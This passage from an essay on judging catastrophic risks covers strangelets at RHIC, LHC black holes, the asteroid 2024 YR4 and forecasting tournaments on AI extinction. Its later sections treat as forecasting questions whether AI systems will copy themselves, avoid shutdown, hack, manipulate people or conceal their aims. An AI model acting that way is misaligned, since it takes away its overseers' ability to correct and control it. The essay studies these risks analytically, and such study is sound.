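A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary matter. A stable one with a negative charge would attract ordinary nuclei and might turn them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine this and other fears.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists, listed what a disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would have to be negatively charged. The four physicists considered each condition unlikely. They also looked for a natural version of the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space,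 have produced about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon without destroying it. Arnon Dar and two other theorists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, made a similar argument about stars. Any strangelets made by cosmic rays in space would eventually end up in stars and blow them up, so astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

Dar's group concluded that the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million. The first version of the Brookhaven report gave upper limits ranging from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions, and said that even the weakest left "a comfortable margin of error".

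The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought both groups had misread their own figures. Dar's group said RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But at their upper limit on the risk, 1 in 500 million a year, a run that long would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

In 2015, Kent added a guess at Brookhaven's mistake to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003). On the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, if a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one dangerous strangelet there on average, with a 37 per cent chance of making none. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster,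 but weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent played devil's advocate and looked for ways the cosmic-ray limits on this risk could fail. Collisions between iron nuclei might be a poor guide to collisions between gold nuclei. Strangelets made on the Moon might move so fast that they broke up before doing damage, while those at RHIC would be slower. Strangelets made in space might decay long before they reached a star, but at RHIC they would need to survive only a moment to reach the surrounding matter. None of this shows that a disaster was likely. As Jaffe and colleagues pointed out in their revised report, a loophole in the cosmic-ray argument does not make strangelets any easier to produce. They relied on the theoretical case for safety, which Kent did not challenge and described as generally regarded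 as convincing.

### How small a risk is small enough

The revised report dropped the phrase about a comfortable margin and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent found that hardly anyone had seriously asked. He suggested starting with expected deaths. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance, the weakest limit in the revised report, means 60,000. These limits are upper bounds rather than estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. But if a limit is the only reassurance we have, we must ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. Kent was sure that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

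Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it absurd to multiply the probability by the world's population. A 1 in 50 million risk is small for one person, about the same as an American's risk of being killed by a shark in a year. But the collider would have imposed it on everyone at once, and a regulator who ignored the number of people exposed would treat a danger to one village the same as a danger to the whole world.

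Kent's paper contains several possible standards, which differ enormously.

| Standard | Highest acceptable chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| The limit that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb test | 3 in a million |
| The "asteroid test": no worse than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid | about 1 in a billion a year |
| Less than one expected death | 1 in 6 billion |
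| Consistency with British rules on radioactive waste | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year |
| The same, counting future generations | 1 in 10²² a year |

Compton, a physicist who helped to lead the bomb project, told an interviewer that the calculated chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans was slightly below the limit he would accept. The surviving analysis gives strong physical arguments that neither would ignite, but it doesn't give a probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made the figure up.

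People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the asteroid test. Kent objects that an existing risk does not justify adding another. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out how many people die of natural causes.

Kent's own strictest standards are hard to meet. If every argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, no single argument can show that a risk is as low as 1 in 10¹⁵ unless disaster would still be extremely improbable if the argument failed. Five independent arguments together could, but physicists rarely have five that share no assumptions. Kent doesn't claim that his figures are final. He wants people to agree on a limit before anyone builds the machine, because a limit chosen afterwards can be set to fit the machine.

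### What the later reviews changed

CERN faced the same questions about its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and its answers about black holes changed several times. In 1999 the Brookhaven physicists called a collider powerful enough to make black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, other physicists calculated that the LHC might make one every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN review stated that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody has observed this radiation, and in 2004 two specialists called it an open question whether real black holes emit it.

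*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) therefore added an argument that holds even if black holes don't evaporate. Cosmic rays would also make black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Dangerous ones would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see the stars. Ord and colleagues praise the study behind this argument because a disaster would require several lines of defence to fail together. They still didn't think the safety report should settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument that it was.

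The 2008 review also had new evidence on strangelets. By then RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron nuclei, and the model that described the gold collisions also described these. The particles' speeds were consistent with the Brookhaven report's assumptions. These results answer part of Kent's criticism, though physicists obtained them by running the machine whose safety was in question. The reviewers acknowledged that the argument from stars assumes that strangelets don't decay quickly, which was another of Kent's points.

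*The Black Hole Case* complains that physicists repeatedly abandoned one safety argument and offered the next with the same conviction. A safety case should change when someone finds a weakness in it, so replacing an argument is not itself a fault. The unchanging confidence is more troubling, because people who have had to replace an argument they thought conclusive have evidence that their judgement is less reliable than they believed. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, whose management had commissioned it. The physicist Francesco Calogero had complained in 2000 that many colleagues seemed more worried about public relations than about complete objectivity.

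A flaw in a safety argument isn't evidence of danger, however. In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed its destruction. Thomas, who denies that our survival biases such estimates, would presumably disagree. After correcting for this bias, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the limit Dar's group had published.

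### Ways of checking an estimate

Ord and colleagues suggest testing a theory on smaller, more common disasters of the same kind. A theory of asteroid impacts implies how often small asteroids should hit the Earth, and astronomers can count those impacts. An engineer who estimates the chance of losing a rocket should be able to say how often a seal will be damaged without failing. This doesn't work for strangelets, because a strangelet would either consume the whole planet or do very little, so there are no smaller disasters to count.

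Calogero proposed that a "blue team" try to assess the risk objectively while a "red team" tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. Kent in effect acted as a red team at RHIC, and his criticism led the Brookhaven physicists to withdraw their claim about a comfortable margin. But a red team is of little use if it reports after the decision, or if nobody has to respond to it. As Kent understood it, the American government had approved the collider partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

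A red team can also mislead, because it can always find an assumption that nobody has proved. Its members should say how likely they think each flaw is and how much it would change the risk estimate. Otherwise a long list of possible flaws may look like evidence of danger.

Independent review is meant to catch what both teams miss. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Kent wanted reviewers with no stake in the experiment, but they are hard to find because almost everyone who understands the calculations hopes to use the collider. Statisticians and risk analysts can't check the particle physics, but they could have caught the mistake about 500 million years.

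People who publish an estimate can also say in advance what would change it. Ellis and colleagues did part of this. They argued from a model in which heavy-ion collisions are too hot for strangelets to form, and they announced that the LHC's first thousand such collisions would be enough for a first test of the model. But they wrote that the test would confirm their assumptions, and didn't say what result would make them stop the collider.

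### Tetlock's case for keeping score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock wants the same discipline for warnings about human affairs. He collected predictions from nearly 300 political and economic experts over about two decades and found that many did little better than chance or simple rules. Vague language had helped them avoid noticing this. Someone who warns that a war "could" break out can claim credit if it does and deny error if it doesn't.

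Vagueness can also mislead the people who have to decide. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military planners told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. If he had written 25 per cent, Kennedy could at least have asked why it was so low.

Tetlock proposes requiring forecasters to give numerical probabilities and dates, and having somebody score them, for example with the Brier score. This holds people who reassure to the same standard as people who warn. He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers have argued that intelligence agencies otherwise swing between opposite errors. Critics attacked the American agencies for missing the September 11 plot, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An agency judged only on its latest mistake has a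 reason to overcorrect, whereas a long record shows whether it generally overestimates or underestimates threats.

Checking a forecaster's track record is more useful when the stakes are high, because a frightening warning gets attention even when its author has often been wrong. But a record on wars and elections can't reveal a bias that concerns only extinction.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, astronomers gave a good public demonstration of how to forecast a rare event. The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered at the end of 2024, had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region but not to threaten humanity.

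The astronomers already had a rule for when to raise the alarm. On 27 January 2025, the estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 per cent. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network formally notified the United Nations, following a procedure that was more than ten years old and that nobody had used before (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). The probability rose to a peak of 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). On 19 February, new observations cut it to 1.5 per cent. Five days later, the network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave it as 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000, as calculated by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a third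 centre.

A forecast can triple and then collapse even when the forecasters are competent. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains that a growing share of the asteroid's possible orbits at first led to an impact. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, about 12,700 kilometres across, covers 1 per cent of that line. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to about 3 per cent. If the next observations rule out the part containing the Earth, the chance falls to zero. A well-calibrated forecast of 1 per cent should reach 3 per cent about a third of the time and otherwise fall. NASA had told the public to expect the figure to keep changing.

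Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a chance of hitting the Moon, which peaked at 4.3 per cent. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* that two of them obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. The asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres. Farnocchia (2026) states in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the new measurements rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

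The miss doesn't show that 3.1 per cent was the right figure, since a miss was likely at that probability. The better evidence for the method is that every new observation could have contradicted the predicted orbit. Forecasters of other dangers could copy much of the procedure by fixing an alarm level in advance, sharing their data, having several groups calculate the risk separately, and publishing each revision with its date.

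The accuracy of asteroid forecasts is much harder to copy. An asteroid obeys laws that astronomers have tested for centuries, and it can't react to a forecast as people can. A government warned of war may make peace or attack first, and a company warned about its AI may fix the fault or hide it. If people prevent a disaster because of a forecast, the forecast may look like a false alarm. Anyone with a good enough telescope could look for YR4, but a company or an army can keep outsiders away from the evidence. More observations of an asteroid also nearly always narrow the range of possible paths, whereas another year of watching international politics or AI research may reveal possibilities that nobody had considered.

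### When checking is slow or dangerous

All this checking takes time. Critics told Kent that his standards would stop experiments, and perhaps progress itself. Kent answers that some delay is unavoidable, and that scientists shouldn't assume that every interesting experiment has to go ahead. For a collider this seems right, since the same experiment can be run a year later. But he also accepts that experiments have some small chance of leading to discoveries that save many lives. Very strict limits on small risks therefore need checking too, because if a year's delay had even a one in a trillion chance of causing a billion deaths, it would cause 0.001 expected deaths, more than 100 times the expected deaths per year under his risk limit of 1 in 10¹⁵.

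Delay is more serious when the disaster could come soon. Suppose the warning behind the earlier precaution, which costs 100 billion dollars and halves the chance of a 10 trillion dollar loss, has a 5 per cent chance of being true. A perfect check would take three months and save the 100 billion if the warning proved false, an average saving of 95 billion dollars. If a true warning means a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster during those months, waiting costs only about 25 million dollars in lost protection, so the government should check first. If it means an even chance, waiting costs 125 billion, and the government should act first and check afterwards. The right order depends not only on the stakes but also on how soon the disaster could come and whether the government can undo the precaution.

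A check can itself be dangerous, as it would be if strangelets were real and physicists had to run a collider to look for them. Kent suggested running a cautious set of experiments before the full programme. The LHC was due to produce about as many heavy-ion collisions as RHIC, which had planned 200 billion, so if every collision is equally risky, the first thousand carry only one 200-millionth of the total risk. This reasoning fails if the danger begins suddenly at some level of power, as Yudkowsky expects with AI.

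Publishing a safety argument can also be dangerous. The wartime analysis of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere was freely available online when Kent began his paper, but the American authorities had withdrawn it by the time he finished. He thought this was probably because of security fears after September 2001. When a safety argument contains details that could help someone build a weapon, a government can show it to outside experts with security clearance and publish their conclusions. The public then has to trust those experts, which makes it more important that some of them have nothing to gain from the project.

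## Whether near-term forecasts can test beliefs about distant catastrophes

Each new observation of the asteroid 2024 YR4 could have contradicted the orbit that astronomers had predicted. A forecast of catastrophe in 2100 cannot be checked this way, but the forecaster may have other beliefs about the next few years that events can contradict. Those events can support one side of a disagreement about the catastrophe only if the two sides expect different things to happen in those years.

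Suppose a worrier gives a catastrophe a 20 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it 1 per cent. They choose an early sign of it, and each estimates how likely the sign is and how likely the catastrophe would be if the sign did or did not appear. Here are two invented versions of their answers.

| | Chance of the sign | Belief after the sign | Belief after no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, worrier | 50% | 30% | 10% |
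| Version 1, sceptic | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Version 2, worrier | 80% | 22% | 12% |
| Version 2, sceptic | 20% | 4.6% | 0.1% |

In the first version they agree on how likely the sign is. The gap between them grows to 28.5 points if the sign appears and shrinks to 9.5 if it doesn't, which averages 19, the gap they started with. A person's present belief is the average of the two beliefs they may hold later, weighted by the chance of the sign. If both people use the same weights, the average gap can't change as long as the worrier stays more worried. Both may learn from the sign, but they have no reason to expect it to bring their beliefs closer.

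In the second version they disagree about the sign, and the gap shrinks to either 17.4 or 11.9 points, whatever happens. The worrier expects the sceptic's estimate to rise, and the sceptic expects the worrier's to fall. So it matters a great deal whether real worriers and sceptics resemble the first pair or the second.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that produced the medians of 3 and 0.38 per cent for extinction through AI ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that about half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Only about 30 of the specialists counted as AI experts.

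The organisers had no practical way to pay people for correct forecasts about extinction, so for questions about the years after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more if they did so accurately. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. Participants worked in teams and could revise their forecasts as they read each other's reasons.

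Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. "Extinction" here means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive, and a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

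| By the end of | AI catastrophe, experts | AI catastrophe, superforecasters | AI extinction, experts | AI extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |

Waiting to see whether we survive would barely test these figures. Survival until 2030 is only 1.0002 times as probable under the superforecasters' extinction estimate as under the experts', and survival until 2100 is only 1.03 times as probable. Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) and says the results persuaded him to lower his own estimate from 33 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent.

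Few participants in the tournament had changed their minds after four months of discussion, even with money on offer for good arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions instead of concentrating on the few that mattered. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters told him that recent progress in AI was probably hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The experts may also have been unusual, since 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction.

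Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Their less flattering explanation is that such people may look for evidence to confirm what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. That may be right, but the difference between near and distant forecasts could also arise without this bias. Someone who thinks the danger will come from machines far more capable than those of 2022 should make alarming forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024.

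Either way, the pattern makes an early test harder. When the organisers compared the participants who were most and least concerned about AI, they found surprisingly little disagreement on 45 questions about the nearer future. On AI, the two groups resembled the first invented pair much more closely than the second.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts, produces a result without waiting for 2100, but it can't expose a mistake that everyone makes. Participants who scored better gave lower estimates of extinction. Among AI experts, the best fifth had a median of 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all the AI experts, but that fifth consisted of five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts only because they were better at predicting each other's forecasts. Hadshar points out that this may simply mean they belong to a small circle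 and have often discussed forecasting together.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date and variant separately. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on four tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

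| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| The score it reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| The score it reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four results, so a ratio of perhaps 4 or 5 to 1 seems fairer. That is still some evidence in the experts' favour, though those who gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in ten didn't foresee it.

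The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of about 60, while the superforecasters were off by a factor of about 32. Specialists may expect too much of technology in general, and may have been less wrong about AI only because it happened to advance quickly. However, the AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, so these results don't show that the AI experts were merely lucky.

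Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still couldn't reliably beat the trend formula.

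The institute also compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the dangers by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. So far, the study doesn't support claims that accurate forecasters are either more or less worried than inaccurate ones. A connection could still appear in 2030, when more questions will have answers, because many of the first 38 concerned unlikely events or slow trends, which are easy to forecast well without understanding much.

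A survey after the tournament suggests that the experts' better results on AI give only limited support to their fears. Among the superforecasters who answered it, the median chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.225 per cent, which rose to 1 per cent when the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. On the same assumption, the experts' median rose from 2 per cent to 6. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six, but the gap grew from under 2 percentage points to 5. Faster progress should therefore worry both groups more without settling their disagreement, since even a superforecaster who became certain that AGI was coming would, at the median, remain far less worried than the experts.

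### A search for better questions

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. They asked both groups to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years.

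The study lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median worrier for 31, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worriers' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Some of that fall was unrelated to the discussions, since three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

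One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would raise their estimates of the risk, and the worriers said that several more years without one would reassure them. But the researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between the estimates of the median pair of one sceptic and one worrier only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

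A question that does little to end a disagreement can still matter for policy. The researchers illustrate a fairly informative question with a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the chance of some warning sign at 20 per cent. If the sign appears, her estimate of the risk rises to 3.4 per cent, and otherwise it falls to 0.4 per cent. She would still be far from agreeing with a worrier at 25 per cent. But the 100 billion dollar precaution in the earlier examples is worth taking if the risk is above 2 per cent, so the sign would lead her to support it. Governments may not need the two sides to agree about the danger if they can find signs that would make both support the same measure.

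Much of the remaining disagreement was about when things might go badly wrong. Both groups put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90 per cent. But the median worrier expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a great fall in population or well-being, the worriers put the chance at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. In 2030 it will still be too early to tell with any confidence whether 2045 or 2450 was the better forecast.

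The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The worriers were readier to trust an argument with several steps, and thought of the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. No single event before 2030 is likely to show which way of reasoning is better. People on each side also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have noticed something new, but it could also leave everyone waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

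The small sample limits what we can conclude. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the worriers. More typical sceptics and worriers might have found it easier to agree on a test.

### Conditional trees

In a second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually. They asked each person which events would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. In a conditional tree, each event leads to branches that show how much more or less likely the final outcome would then be. The researchers wrote 75 precise questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters then judged how informative each answer would be.

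The score was the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that learning the answer would remove on average. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the answer reveals whether extinction happens. The 5 per cent in the 2023 study is a different measure, because it concerned the gap between two people's views. Two people who are equally surprised by an event can both learn a lot from it without moving closer together, like the first invented pair.

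The best question, at 6.3 per cent, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet with an ineffectual response. It would therefore provide an early test of one catastrophe only through another. The second-best, at 3.6 per cent, was whether AI systems would, by 2030, take away some basic freedom from a substantial part of a country's population, for example by keeping at least 5 per cent of adults from voting in a national election. None of the ten popular AI questions that the researchers took from forecasting websites scored above 0.3 per cent.

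Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but this figure rests on eight people who spent no more than a minute on each judgement. The difference suggests that forecasting sites have mostly been asking the wrong questions, at least for this purpose. The popular questions included whether a computer would pass a particular Turing test and when machines would match human intelligence, and people could know the answers to both and still know little about whether such machines would kill people.

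### Two public tests of the speed of progress

In 2021 and 2022 Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on. Both took the danger seriously, but Yudkowsky expected AI's abilities to arrive in sudden jumps, while Christiano expected steadier growth. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent.

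In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this result at least about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should therefore have come to favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on this question, which is a modest change after several years. The result favoured Yudkowsky much more strongly over the superforecasters, who had given it a probability of 2.3 per cent.

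The Olympiad tested beliefs about how quickly AI would learn mathematics. It provides only weak evidence about sudden jumps, because a Google DeepMind system had already come within a point of gold in 2024, so progress looks fairly gradual. It provides even weaker evidence about danger. The gold medal that worried Yudkowsky would please Barnett and his co-authors, who want to automate the whole economy. Treating the medal as evidence of danger requires a separate argument, with its own evidence, that fast progress leaves too little time to make AI safe.

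The second test is more detailed. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, made many predictions about the years immediately ahead in its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It estimated that the things it could measure had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged that most of its descriptive predictions were on track. At that pace, developments that the scenario places at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication, would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029.

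The group deserves credit for making predictions that could fail and for publishing an unflattering grade. Outsiders should still check the grading, because the group interpreted its own predictions. If progress runs at two-thirds of the predicted speed, the forecast is wrong about the date but much closer than a forecast of little change.

The grade again measures speed. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and another in which people slow down and keep control, and they share the same story up to late 2027. Every prediction the group has graded so far is therefore part of both, so a perfect grade would have made both endings more credible without favouring either.

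Experts outside these circles have erred in the other direction. In a 2026 report on its standing panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The same thing happened in the tournament. People who said that AI would improve quickly have a better record than those who doubted it, and governments should take that into account when they plan for more capable systems. Predicting what those systems would do with their abilities is a separate question, and nobody has a record on it yet.

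### Whether forecasting skill carries over

According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project selected the top 2 per cent of its volunteers each year as superforecasters, and its questions mostly had probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent. As the comparison of forecasters F and G showed, it would take a very long time to learn from such questions how well someone estimates very small risks. Hadshar acknowledges that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike any in the past.

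One reply is that good forecasters have habits that should help with any question, such as starting from past frequencies and changing their minds in small steps. The tournament gives this some support, since both groups used the past sensibly and gave similar answers where it was a good guide, as with ordinary epidemics. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, which had few or no past cases to count. Starting from past frequencies can also mislead forecasters when something new is happening, which may be why the superforecasters were slower than the AI experts to expect the progress in AI that followed.

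Nobody else has a better record than the superforecasters, but that would only be a reason to prefer them to other people if we had to trust somebody. It doesn't make their estimate reliable. The choice of record matters too. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that some of the forecasters with the strongest recent results, including the team Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does, though he admitted that a handful of examples proves little.

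In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued before the tournament that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because results come slowly and good near-term proxies for distant events are hard to find. Their criticism carries weight because Tetlock did much to make such contests respectable.

A more promising approach is to test the reasons behind an estimate instead of the forecaster. Suppose one superforecaster gave a low estimate because she thought recent progress in AI was hype, and another because he thought an AI could never reach people on remote islands. Events since 2022 have largely undermined the first reason but don't bear on the second. Both forecasters may have made the same mistake about the Olympiad, but only the first should change her estimate much. Likewise, someone who feared AI mainly because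 he expected rapid progress has gained support from the past few years, while someone who feared it because he expected AIs to conceal their aims needs evidence about concealment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how far we should trust the forecast for 2100 of whichever side proves right about 2030. We should trust it a good deal more if the reasons that side's 2030 forecasts succeeded also support its forecast for 2100, but only slightly more if the side was right about computing power and benchmark scores while its fears or hopes depend on what AIs will want.

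### Questions about danger rather than speed

A question is useful only if the two sides give its possible answers different probabilities, the answer bears on danger, and the answer arrives while people can still act. Barnett's demand for novel predictions covers the first condition. Most benchmarks fail the second, and the highest-scoring question in the conditional-tree study fails the third.

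Some forecasts about controlling AI come close to testing these beliefs. Before a developer trains a more capable model, Yudkowsky and Sam Marks could each predict how often the safety methods that worked on the previous model will fail on the new one. If failures kept getting rarer as models became more capable, this would support Marks's belief that we can learn from weaker systems, while repeated failures of methods that had seemed reliable would support Yudkowsky's doubts. Yudkowsky could still say that the failure he fears will come only when an AI is strong enough to win, so the results could support his view but not count against it unless he also said what he expects to see before then.

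Other questions concern whether AIs seek power that nobody gave them. One, from the conditional-tree study, is whether by 2050 developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI costing more than $5 million because it has done something like hack computers, manipulate people or spread copies of itself. The break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 involved one of these behaviours. A single incident may have an innocent explanation, so better questions are how often such incidents happen per million hours of agent work, and whether the rate falls after developers try to fix the problem. A sceptic who expects ordinary engineering to work should predict a steep fall.

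The sides also disagree about how well society will respond, which is easier to observe than an AI's motives. They could predict how long a developer will take to report a serious incident, whether the developer will withdraw the model, and whether a competitor will make the same mistake within a year. Good outcomes would reassure some of those who are worried even if AI kept improving quickly, since half of those who lowered their estimates in the 2023 study did so because people in power had begun to pay attention.

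For each question they ask, people should write down beforehand how each possible answer would change their estimate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, when their questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. Suppose a sceptic said she would triple her estimate if an AI proved able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens and her estimate stays the same, she should have to explain why. So should a worrier who said he would relax if there were no such finding by 2030, but is still just as alarmed.

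## What false alarms and ignored warnings have cost

Forecasters can write down in advance what would change their minds, but governments often have to act before any of it happens. How probable a danger should be before they act depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The rule for doctors and juries sets the threshold probability at *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a missed danger. If missing the danger is only twice as bad as a false alarm, because the precaution itself ruins or kills people, the threshold is one in three, far above the doctors' 1 per cent.

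A low bar for risk predictions is therefore attractive if false alarms do little harm and missed warnings are disastrous, but much less so if false alarms also do serious harm. People on each side of the dispute can find real decisions that seem to support them.

### Swine flu in 1976

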